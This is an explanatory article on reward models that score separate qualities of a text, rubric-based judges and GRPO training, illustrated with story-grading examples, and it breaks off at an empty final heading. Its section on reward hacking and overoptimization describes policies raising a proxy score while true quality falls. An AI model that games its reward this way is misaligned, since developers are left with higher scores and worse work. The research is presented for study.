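# Reward models that score separate qualities of a text, and what happens when a language model is trained on the sum

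## From a graded text to a trained model

A reward model is a program that takes a text and returns a numerical score for how good it is. Developers use these scores to train language models. The language model writes a text, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. This kind of trial-and-error training is called reinforcement learning, and the language model being trained is called the policy.

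An answer key can supply the score for a mathematics problem, but a short story has no key, so someone has to decide what counts as good. A machine then has to apply that decision many thousands of times, because a training run produces far more text than people could read. The older method gave the whole text a single score. Many developers now have a machine grade several qualities separately, such as coherence, pacing and character, and add up the grades.

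### One number for the whole text

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins with comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Engineers then take a language model, fit it with an output that produces a single number, and train it until the preferred answer tends to get the higher number. If the preferred text scores r₁ and the other r₂, training minimises

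−log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The term σ(r₁ − r₂) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would pick the first text. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The estimate depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it, and a score of zero has no special meaning.

### One training step, with four stories

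The training algorithm in most of the work on rubrics is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced for mathematics problems. It works the same way for fiction. Take the prompt "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper's last night on duty". The policy generates four different stories, and the reward model gives each an overall score out of ten. The algorithm then works out each story's advantage, which measures how far the story lies above or below its group:

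advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

| Story | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +3 | +1.34 |
| B | 7 | +1 | +0.45 |
| C | 5 | −1 | −0.45 |
| D | 3 | −3 | −1.34 |

The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. The algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make the words of A and B more probable after this prompt and the words of C and D less probable. The size of the change depends on the advantage. Every word of a story gets the same advantage, so if A has a strong opening and a weak ending, training reinforces both.

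Two mechanisms keep the step small. One removes the incentive to move any word's probability outside a narrow band around its old value. The other penalizes the policy's distance from a reference copy of itself. Then the cycle repeats with new prompts and new stories. Real groups are larger than four, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. The method's main saving comes from using the group average to estimate what reward to expect. The earlier algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) needs a second network for this, usually about as large as the policy.

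Dividing by the standard deviation can make small differences in score affect training as much as large ones. Had the four stories scored 6.3, 6.1, 5.9 and 5.7, their advantages would have been exactly the same as in the table. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a known bias towards prompts whose answers vary little in score. Some researchers drop the division, but this gives less weight to hard questions that the policy rarely gets right. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate also depends on the group's size and on the convention for computing the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four inside the square root would lower story A's advantage from 1.34 to 1.16. If all four stories tie, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about quality from the group.

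### From one score to a rubric

Suppose story B, which scored 7 overall, gets a 9 for coherence, a 4 for pacing and an 8 for character. Each of these broad qualities is called an aspect, and the three scores form a vector. GRPO needs one reward per story, so the scores have to be combined. The rule for combining them is called the aggregation, and it is usually a weighted sum.

An aspect such as pacing is open to interpretation, so many systems instead use criteria, which are specific checks that a text either passes or fails. A rubric lists the criteria or aspects with their weights, and a judge is a language model that grades a text against the rubric. Separate scores can also come from extra numerical outputs on one network, or from several networks that each detect one type of error. A holistic judgement is a single verdict on the whole text, given without scoring its parts.

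Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the standard formula. With cⱼ equal to 1 if the text meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ the criterion's weight, the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

which always falls between 0 and 1. Their rubrics concern medicine and science, and they set the weights by label: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid. The same weights work on an invented story rubric. Say the ending must follow from what the characters did (essential), every scene must change the situation (important), one detail should fix the time and place (optional), and the story must avoid the it-was-all-a-dream ending (pitfall). A story that meets everything except the demand on its scenes gets 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76. Its other merits have partly made up for the flat scenes, and the name for that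 is compensation.

### Why people split quality into parts

Much of the case for splitting the reward by quality comes from *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). Annotators marked three types of error in paragraph-length answers to factual questions: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages; wrong or unverifiable facts; and missing information. These marks show what is wrong with an answer, and often in which sentence, while an overall preference shows only which answer was judged better. Both tasks took a worker about six minutes per question.

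Concrete questions may also be easier to agree on. Two annotators agreed on relevance for 83% of sentence fragments, on factual errors for 92% of sentences and on completeness for 85% of answers. Wu and colleagues report lower agreement on overall comparisons. These raw percentages include agreement by chance, which is high when most sentences contain no error. The reward models showed a similar gap. The one for completeness picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the one trained on overall preference and 50% for guessing at random. The two tests may differ in difficulty, though, because the completeness pairs came from annotators' corrections and the preference pairs from direct votes.

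Essay marking suggests that a narrower question helps only if the raters also share a standard for answering it. *ICLE++* (2026) reports on essays scored both overall and by trait. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.755 for overall quality but only above 0.6 for the traits as a group. Prompt adherence and thesis clarity had the most large disagreements, even though both sound concrete. Some of the disagreement came from the scale, because when an essay fell just short of a 3, some annotators gave it 2.5 and others rounded up.

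Separate rewards also let developers adjust the weight on each quality, which a single preference score does not allow. Wu and colleagues held the weights on facts and completeness fixed and set the weight on relevance to 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. As the weight increased, the average length of the answers fell from about 110 to 99 to 75. The overall benefit of separate rewards was modest. Annotators who compared whole answers preferred those from the model trained on separate rewards in 30.5% of cases and those from the model trained on a single preference reward in 24.5%, and called the rest ties.

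### Reward hacking

Training raises a score that is only a proxy for the intended quality, however that score is produced. Reward hacking means raising the score while the quality stalls or falls. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the scoring is flawed from cases where a loosely built environment lets the system bypass the task. In story grading, the problem is almost entirely flawed scoring, since the policy can only write.

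Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied the first formal definition. Let J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) be the reward that a policy π earns on average under the proxy and under the true standard. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the omission is harmless because no such reversal exists.

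The weights can also be wrong. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, but the owner pays the robot 1 for each. The robot earns more for the attic and bedroom together than for the kitchen (2 against 1), although the kitchen is worth more (3 against 2.5). Equal weights on a story rubric carry the same risk if readers care more about coherence than about two other qualities combined.

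Skalse and colleagues also proved that if policies can choose actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is safe in this sense only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. They acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A proxy fails it if any harmful step exists, even one that a training run might never take.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment on optimising against an imperfect reward model. The researchers worked at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the labels instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to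 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's output has moved from where it started. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

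where α and β depend on the proxy. For the simpler method of generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, it followed R(d) = d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/2β and declines from there. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy hardly beat chance. A penalty on the policy's distance from its starting point, the usual safeguard, worked much like stopping early and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance.

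In this experiment, "true quality" is the score from another, larger reward model, so the result shows more directly how two reward models' scores diverge than how a reward model's scores diverge from a reader's judgment. The pattern has nonetheless persisted, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same inverted U in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model. It calls the decline overoptimization, where a higher proxy score comes with a strictly lower true reward.

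### From photo albums to rubrics

Rewards with several parts predate the current language models. In *What Makes A Good Story?*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to tell a story about five photographs and rewarded each sentence for relevance, coherence and expressiveness. The relevance reward rose when the sentence named things that human captions of the photograph mentioned. The coherence reward was a language model's estimate of how likely the sentence was to follow from the one before. The expressiveness reward fell when the sentence repeated earlier phrases. The three rewards had equal weight, and training compared each sample with the average of its group, as GRPO would later do.

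The main comparison was with the same network trained on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human-written text. That version got the higher BLEU score, but its stories were full of lines like "we had a lot of people there". Raters compared the two versions on 500 sets of photographs and preferred the one trained on the three-part reward by 72% to 19% on coherence, with similar margins on the other two qualities. All three component scores also ended well above those of the network before reinforcement learning, so in this case every part rose along with the sum. One story from the version trained on the three-part reward still ended with "we all had a lot of people there", and the raters were not asked which story was better as a whole.

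Written criteria have a different origin. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces them to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model's feedback follows a list of principles in plain language. Gunjal and colleagues combined written criteria with GRPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters. A strong language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each of some 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, working from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. Compared with training on a judge's simple grades from 1 to 10, the best rubric method did up to 31% better in relative terms on HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and 7% better on a multiple-choice science test.

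Part of the improvement comes from the reference answers. In a smaller comparison on HealthBench, training on the bare grade gave a score of 23.9%. Letting the judge see a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, rubrics written without one gave 32.0%, and rubrics written with one gave 35.9%. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, so some of the HealthBench gain there may reflect the judge's own errors. The multiple-choice gain, which is smaller, does not have this problem.

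In the most successful version, the judge read the whole rubric and returned one grade. This worked better than the weighted sum, whose fixed weights Gunjal and colleagues found easier to interpret but potentially brittle. The sum still spread, and by August 2026 Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, could call rubric-based training "a standard way" to improve models on tasks without checkable answers. Shan and Shao list Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the production models whose technical reports describe rubric-like criteria. The criteria for GLM-5's chat and role-play data include expressiveness, creativity and coherence.

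Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a longer list of criteria is still a proxy. A longer list also raises a problem that a single score hides. After aggregation, GRPO uses only the total, and very different stories can have the same total, so a rising total doesn't guarantee that every quality is improving.

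## How separate scores are produced

Developers get separate scores in three main ways. They train one network with several numerical outputs, train a separate network to detect each kind of error, or have a general-purpose language model grade the text against a rubric. The trained networks take little compute to run but need thousands of rated examples. A general-purpose model can work from written instructions alone, but it uses more compute per grade, and small changes to the prompt can change its scores.

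### One network with several outputs

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a reward model that gives each response 19 ratings and then combines them into one score. They wanted to keep information that developers often discard by converting ratings into preference pairs. After the conversion, two responses rated 1 and 5 look the same as two rated 2 and 3.

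ArmoRM starts from Llama-3 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, in a version that some of the same researchers had already trained as an ordinary preference reward model. For a prompt x and a response y, the network's last layer yields a list of 4,096 numbers, f(x, y). Wang and colleagues froze the network so that its parameters no longer changed. On top they put a linear layer W, which computes each rating as a weighted sum of those numbers, and they fitted it by squared error:

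minimise the average of ‖Wᵀf(x, y) − r‖²

where r is the list of ratings in the data. The ratings came from eight datasets with different scales, such as 0 to 4, 1 to 10, or simply safe and unsafe, so Wang and colleagues converted them all to a range from 0 to 1. Each response had only some of the 19 ratings, and the training skipped the missing ones. Two datasets both rated helpfulness, but people had rated one and GPT-4 the other under different instructions, so ArmoRM has two outputs for helpfulness. One of the 19 outputs is coherence and five concern computer code. None covers pacing or character, so anyone who wanted to score stories this way would first need a collection of rated stories.

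A second, much smaller network, the gate, sets how much each rating counts. Its input is the prompt alone. The final score is

R(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(x) rᵢ(x, y), with gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 and Σ gᵢ(x) = 1

where gᵢ is the weight on rating i, and rᵢ is that rating after a correction for a bias towards long answers. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on pairs of responses from ten preference datasets, keeping everything else frozen, to minimise

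−log σ(β(R_chosen − R_rejected))

This is the usual preference loss with one extra learned factor, β, which multiplies the difference between two ratings. Ratings lie between 0 and 1, so their differences are small. β starts at 100, which turns a difference of 0.02 into 2.

ArmoRM's gate can weight safety heavily for a prompt that invites a dangerous answer and very lightly for a mathematics question. The gate makes less difference within a single GRPO step, because all the responses in a group answer the same prompt and so get the same weights. Within the group, ArmoRM's score is an ordinary weighted sum.

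Training took little computing power but a lot of data. An ordinary processor was enough to fit the linear layer, and one graphics card was enough to train the gate. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports 585,400 rated samples for the ratings and about a million samples for the gate. That later paper trained a preference output and several rating outputs together, with only 20,000 rated samples, and found that the preference training also improved the ratings.

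ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test in which a reward model picks the better of two responses. The preference model it was built on scored 83.6. ArmoRM improved on it mainly in difficult chat questions (from 65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3). A reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. These results measure the combined score, so they don't show whether each of the 19 ratings is right.

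The architecture also limits the scores, because a linear layer on a frozen network can use only what the network's 4,096 numbers already represent, and this network had been trained on overall preferences. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the internals of ArmoRM with those of Skywork-Reward, a model of similar size with a single output, on about 695 pairs of responses that tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. For each pair, Nadaf measured how far the better response was ahead at each layer and recorded where the lead first reached half its final size. In Skywork-Reward, this point came about 90% of the way through the network for all four qualities. In ArmoRM, the point came earlier, at 64% to 78% on average, and varied much more from pair to pair.

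Nadaf also listed the ten components of each network that contributed most to the score for each quality. Any two qualities shared nine or ten of these components in Skywork-Reward, but only six to eight in ArmoRM. ArmoRM's scores seem to rely on partly different parts of the network, though they are far from independent. The directions representing the four qualities inside the model all pointed broadly the same way, with cosine similarities between 0.341 and 0.954 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical).

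The lists of components are weaker evidence than they appear, because when Nadaf swapped a component's activity between two responses, the effect on the score was almost unrelated to the component's measured contribution (average rank correlation −0.027). Nadaf's software also treats ArmoRM's score by default as the plain average of the 19 outputs, which leaves out the gate. ArmoRM favoured confident wording and heavy formatting while Skywork-Reward penalised both, but each bias was tested on only two pairs, which is too few to rely on.

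### A separate model for each kind of error

Wu and colleagues had annotators mark irrelevant text, factual errors and missing information in a language model's answers, then trained a separate reward model for each type of error. They had 3,853 training questions, each with passages that contained the answer. They trained a small language model, T5-large, on human-written answers to 1,000 of the questions, and annotators marked the errors in its answers to the other 2,853.

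The three reward models work at different scales. The relevance model checks every sub-sentence, which is a piece of text between commas or semicolons, and the factuality model checks every sentence. Both give +1 if they detect no error and −1 if they detect one. The completeness model gives one score to the whole answer, and it learned from pairs in which one answer left out less than the other. The reward for word t is

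rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1(t = Tⱼᵏ) wₖ Rₖ(x, y, j) − β log [P(aₜ) / P_start(aₜ)]

The index k runs over the three reward models, and j runs over the segments that model k checks. Each segment's score is assigned to its last word, at position Tⱼᵏ. The weights wₖ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The last term penalises the policy for making word aₜ much more likely than the starting model did.

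Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitude. The answer's first sentence wrongly says that it takes longer, and receives 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factual accuracy. The next sentence correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there, and receives 0.3 and 0.5. The whole answer then receives 0.3 for completeness. The total is positive (0.9), but the negative reward is placed at the end of the false sentence, so the training algorithm can treat the two sentences differently, whereas a single reward for the finished text would not indicate which sentence was false.

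People compared the models' answers to 200 test questions. The model trained on separate rewards made fewer errors of fact, relevance and repetition than the one trained on overall preferences. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. Both kinds of training reduced factual errors, but preference training increased irrelevant and repetitive text, while training on separate rewards slightly reduced it. However, the share of sub-sentences that the relevance model scored as error-free was 51.3% both before and after training.

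This comparison changes two things at once, because the separate rewards divide quality into types and also give feedback at points within the text. Wu and colleagues changed only the placement in another experiment, where they trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic language and scored the text either once at the end or after every sentence. Scoring every sentence reduced the toxicity score from 0.192 to 0.081, while scoring once at the end reduced it to 0.130. It also produced more fluent text. Some of the benefit on the question-answering task may therefore come from where the scores were placed. Rubric methods that give one reward to a finished text would not get that part of the benefit.

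Changing the weights showed how closely the three qualities were tied together. As the weight on relevance rose and the answers became shorter, the other two scores fell:

| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |

The relevance and facts columns give the share of segments in which the reward model found no error. The completeness score has no fixed range. Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the policy took from the passages. Background material makes an answer more complete, and staying close to the source makes it more accurate, but the relevance model penalises text that does not address the question directly. The numbers in the table come from the same reward models that supplied the training signal, so as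 a check Wu and colleagues read 30 examples and found the pattern in 24.

They also removed one reward at a time. Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Average length rose from 102 to 179, and the completeness score rose from 0.266 to 0.742. Without the factuality reward, the policy answered directly, ignored the passages and invented facts. The relevance score reached 0.716, the highest of any version, while the factuality score fell from 0.825 to 0.640. Without the completeness reward, answers became concise but incomplete.

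With all three rewards, the scores did not rise together. The factuality score rose steadily. Relevance rose quickly for the first 250 training steps and then fell, while completeness fell first and rose later, until all three settled. Wu and colleagues conclude that the reward models compete. They compare relevance and completeness to precision and recall in a search engine, where returning more results brings in more relevant ones but also more irrelevant ones.

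The detectors were not very accurate. The relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, and the factuality model 77.8% of sentences. Wu and colleagues looked at 20 of the relevance model's mistakes, and all of them concerned background information. The relevance model was therefore least reliable on the kind of text where relevance and completeness conflicted, so its errors may have caused some of the competition between them.

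Running three small networks added only about 1% to training time compared with preference training. Most of the work is preparation, because each new task needs its own error types, annotations and trained detectors.

### A judge with a rubric

A developer using a rubric judge can add a new quality by writing a sentence. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys how people set up such judges and describes a common arrangement in which the judge receives one criterion at a time, writes a short critique of the text, and then answers true or false.

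They then varied each part of this arrangement and trained two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions. The judge had either 3 billion or 20 billion parameters, and a larger model graded the results. Four tests for each combination of policy and judge gave 16 comparisons for every choice, and most of the differences were small.

A judge can mark each check in a rubric as true or false, or grade it on a scale. Five equally weighted true-or-false checks can produce only six different totals, so responses often tie, and a group in which all of them tie gives GRPO no training signal. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ratings from 0 to 10 reduced ties in all eight settings. They also led to better policies in 10 of the 16 comparisons, seven of eight with the larger judge and three of eight with the smaller one.

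The ratings were not more accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts with a majority vote of three stronger models, and the larger judge matched that vote less often when it gave ratings. Finer grades apparently helped by giving the training algorithm a usable signal in more groups.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software framework for rubric judges, compares one judge's scores with reference labels on 100 artificial chatbot conversations. The judge matched the label exactly 87% of the time on a yes-or-no check of factual accuracy, and 38% to 58% of the time on four graded qualities such as naturalness. On the graded qualities, it was within one step of the label 85% to 93% of the time, though it tended to give scores towards the ends of the scale. An exact match is easier with two options than with several, and the test had only one yes-or-no criterion,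 so the gap is weak evidence of which format is better in general.

Several systems allow partial credit on each criterion. The judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives 0, 0.5 or 1, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses yes, part or no. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) includes a version with four levels of credit. Shan and Shao see descriptions of several levels as a compromise between pass-or-fail lists, which are easy to add up but coarse, and written critiques, which are expressive but hard to turn into a number.

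A judge may also need the option to answer that it cannot tell, for example when a criterion about the ending is applied to the first chapter of a novel. *Autorubric* allows this answer and lets the developer choose whether to leave the criterion out of the total, count it as failed or give partial credit. Leaving it out also removes its weight from the denominator, so the other criteria count for more.

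In Zhang and colleagues' tests, asking the judge for its verdict before its critique gave the best policy, alone or tied, in 12 of 16 settings, including all eight with the smaller judge. Asking for the critique first makes the judge look at the text before answering, but they suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it.

When a judge grades every criterion in one call, its opinion of one quality can affect its scores for the others. Psychologists call this the halo effect and have long documented it in human raters. *Autorubric* therefore makes a separate call for each criterion. *MatrixReward* (2026) has one version that does the same and another that grades all the criteria in one call.

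Zhang and colleagues found that grading all the criteria together gave a better policy in only six of 16 comparisons and made the verdicts less accurate in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge also became more lenient, passing more criteria at every position in the rubric, especially the early and middle ones, so the order of the criteria affected the grade. The larger judge changed much less.

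Checking each criterion in a separate call requires many calls during training. Zhang and colleagues had 17,011 medical training questions and generated eight responses to each. With ten criteria per question, one pass through the questions would take about 1.4 million calls. The bill grows more slowly than the number of calls because providers can reuse their processing of the repeated text. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of calls in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* by choosing which criteria are worth checking, and report results competitive with ordinary GRPO.

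Decision models are a newer, cheaper kind of judge. They take the text and all the criteria in one request and return only a probability for each permitted answer, with no written reasoning. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three fast commercial language models on texts that people had already graded. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much and took 5 to 350 times as long, but each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most six of 27 comparisons. Both kinds of judge tended to make the same mistakes. The study tested only grading and did not train a policy on the scores.

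A rubric can apply the same qualities to every text, or it can be written for one prompt, which allows more specific criteria. A rubric for the lighthouse story could include whether the events take place on the keeper's last night, which no general rubric would cover.

Language models usually write these specific rubrics. In *MatrixReward*, the model is given four answers to the prompt, ranked by quality, and writes three to five criteria, each weighted from 1 to 3. It is instructed to use the differences between the answers and not to reward length for its own sake. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications*, the criteria should overlap little, so that one mistake is not penalized twice, and should be hard for a policy to satisfy with keywords or padding.

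*ARES* (2026) compares the two approaches in training. Training with question-specific rubrics gave an average score of 52.69 across the paper's benchmarks, compared with 51.79 for a fixed list with items such as accuracy and clarity, and 49.53 for a judge without a rubric. The specific rubrics helped most on a test of following instructions, where they gained 9.22 points. The fixed list did better on HealthBench and on WritingBench, a test of writing, which suggests that broad qualities may be enough for some kinds of writing. Fixed aspects also let a developer follow the average score for a quality such as pacing through a whole training run and see whether it falls, which is not possible when the criteria change with every prompt.

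These tests give mixed support for current practice. They support separate calls, but give weaker support for using true-or-false verdicts or putting the critique first. They do not clearly show that specific rubrics work better than fixed ones for writing. Most of the evidence comes from small policies that answered factual questions, and the results might differ for stories.

### Several aspects, one preference

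Some judges consider each aspect without scoring it. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such judge for fiction, built at Alibaba as part of a method called RLCS. The judge receives the background to a story and two possible continuations. It writes an analysis of their coherence, originality, emotional engagement, and fidelity to the outline and characters, then names the better continuation.

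Li and colleagues started with more than 4,000 pairs of continuations. Professional screenwriters had picked the better one in each pair without giving reasons, so Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the analyses. They kept the roughly 1,400 that led to the screenwriters' choice regardless of which continuation came first. They trained the judge on these examples, then on the remaining pairs and on further pairs where several strong models agreed, with a reward of +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one.

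On 500 new pairs, the judge agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A conventional reward model of the same size, which gave each story a single number, agreed 54.1% of the time, little better than guessing.

Li and colleagues then used the judge to train a 72-billion-parameter model to write stories. In one test they changed only the source of the reward, and people preferred stories from the model trained with the new judge over stories from the one trained with the conventional reward model 62.7% of the time. The model trained with the full method also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, winning 59.1% of comparisons and losing 25.4%.

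The story-writing model never receives the judge's detailed analysis, which Li and colleagues credit for the better stories, though the analysis may well make the judge's verdicts more accurate. For each group of stories, the training program picks one at random as a reference and gives every other story +1 if the judge prefers it to the reference and −1 if not. Suppose four stories deserve 9, 7, 5 and 3 out of ten, and the judge is perfect. If the reference is the best story, the other three all get −1, although they differ widely in quality. If the reference is the third-best, the top two both get +1.

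*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that scores on each criterion can always be converted into a preference between two texts, but the scores cannot be recovered from the preference. A developer who uses a judge like Li and colleagues' also has no weights to adjust, because the judge balances originality against coherence anew in each verdict. If the stories become more original but their pacing gets worse, the developer cannot tell from the rewards alone.

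## Whether the scores measure different things

A judge who likes a story's prose may give it high marks for everything, so its score for pacing may have little to do with pacing. This is the halo effect, in which one impression affects every rating. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites 1920 work by the psychologist Edward Thorndike for the history of the effect in human raters.

A pacing score should agree with other measures of pacing, such as readers' ratings, and differ from measures of other qualities, such as character. Psychologists call the first property convergent validity and the second discriminant validity. A pacing score that only reflects how much readers like a story overall can still agree fairly well with their pacing ratings, because those ratings also partly reflect how much they liked the story. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) finds that research on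 language-model judges has concentrated on agreement with other measures and paid little attention to whether the scores measure the qualities they are named for.

Most of the evidence consists of correlations, which range from −1 to 1. Kendall's correlation is the share of story pairs that two sets of scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a value of 0.4 means the scores agree on the order of 70% of pairs. Spearman's correlation also compares rankings and is usually somewhat higher.

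### How people rate stories

*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) introduced HANNA, a collection of 1,056 short stories. Each of its 96 prompts has one story by a person and ten by different computer systems, the best of them based on GPT-2. Three people rated every story from 1 to 5 on relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. To see how the criteria were related, Chhun and colleagues averaged the three people's ratings on each criterion and compared machine-written stories for the same prompt with each other, much as GRPO compares stories within a group.

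The average Kendall correlation between two criteria was 0.41. Coherence and engagement correlated most strongly (0.62), and relevance and surprise most weakly (0.16). Relevance correlated weakly with the other criteria, which makes sense because an excellent story can ignore its prompt. Chhun and colleagues conclude that the six criteria measure distinct aspects of a story and that a shorter list could not replace them.

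The raters did not agree closely, however. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of their averaged ratings was 0.28 for surprise, 0.29 for coherence, 0.46 for engagement and 0.56 for complexity. If the errors in the coherence and engagement ratings were unrelated, noise would limit the correlation between the two to about √(0.29 × 0.46), or 0.37, so the link between them looks suspiciously strong. Even the upper ends of the margins of error would raise this limit only to 0.51. The same people rated both criteria, so a rater's leniency or liking for a story probably raised both scores. The comparison is rough, because the reliability figures and the correlations come from different calculations.

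*StoryER* (Chen, Vo and colleagues, 2022) reports much higher agreement. It uses ten aspects, including the opening, the ending, character and humour, and each rater scored only the three to five they felt most confident about. When two people rated the same aspect of a story, their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.913. Letting raters choose their aspects probably helped. Spearman correlation also ignores one rater being consistently harsher than another, which counts as disagreement in the HANNA figure. Even high agreement doesn't show that the aspects measure different things, since two readers who both loved a story might praise its opening and ending without judging them separately. The paper relates each aspect to a story's popularity but does not report how the aspects correlate with one another.

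Chen and colleagues' tests of automatic scorers show that coherence and appeal can diverge. An earlier scorer, built to detect broken plots, correlated at 0.729 with people's coherence ratings but only 0.164 with how much people liked a different set of machine-written stories. Their own model, trained on readers' votes, correlated at 0.343 with liking and 0.194 with coherence. When they added deliberately damaged stories to its training, its correlation with coherence rose to 0.747 and its correlation with liking fell to 0.266. They had kept badly incoherent stories out of the set used to test liking, so coherence had less chance to affect how much people liked those stories.

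### Whether judges agree with readers on each aspect

In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) had language models rate the HANNA stories on the same six criteria. The best judge, a model with 13 billion parameters, had an average Kendall correlation of 0.25 with the human ratings of the same criterion. Averaging the ratings over all the stories from each system raised the correlation to 0.70, close to the 0.73 for an individual human rater. A judge can therefore be useful for ranking story-writing systems but unreliable for scoring single stories, which training requires.

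The judge's written explanations don't guarantee that each score measures its named criterion, such as surprise. The explanations used different vocabulary for each criterion, which could suggest that the judge considered the criteria separately, but people who checked a sample of 100 found that 31 contained claims the story didn't support.

Later results vary. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a judge with human raters on 11 dimensions of human-written stories. The highest Kendall correlation was 0.31, for elaboration, which depends heavily on length and detail. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) cites a study of psychological depth in which the correlation averaged 0.51 over five dimensions and reached 0.68 for empathy. That study's human raters agreed well with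 one another, which gave the judge a clearer standard to match.

Agreement between several judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because judges can share a standard that differs from people's. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 LLM judges on answers in Indian languages. On linguistic acceptability, the average correlation was 0.356 between pairs of judges and 0.357 between pairs of people, but only 0.207 between judges and people. For a criterion with verifiable requirements, judges agreed with people (0.418) nearly as well as people agreed with one another (0.474). Averaging more judges brought the scores closer to the judges' shared standard, which differed from what the people valued.

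### How strongly judges' scores correlate with each other

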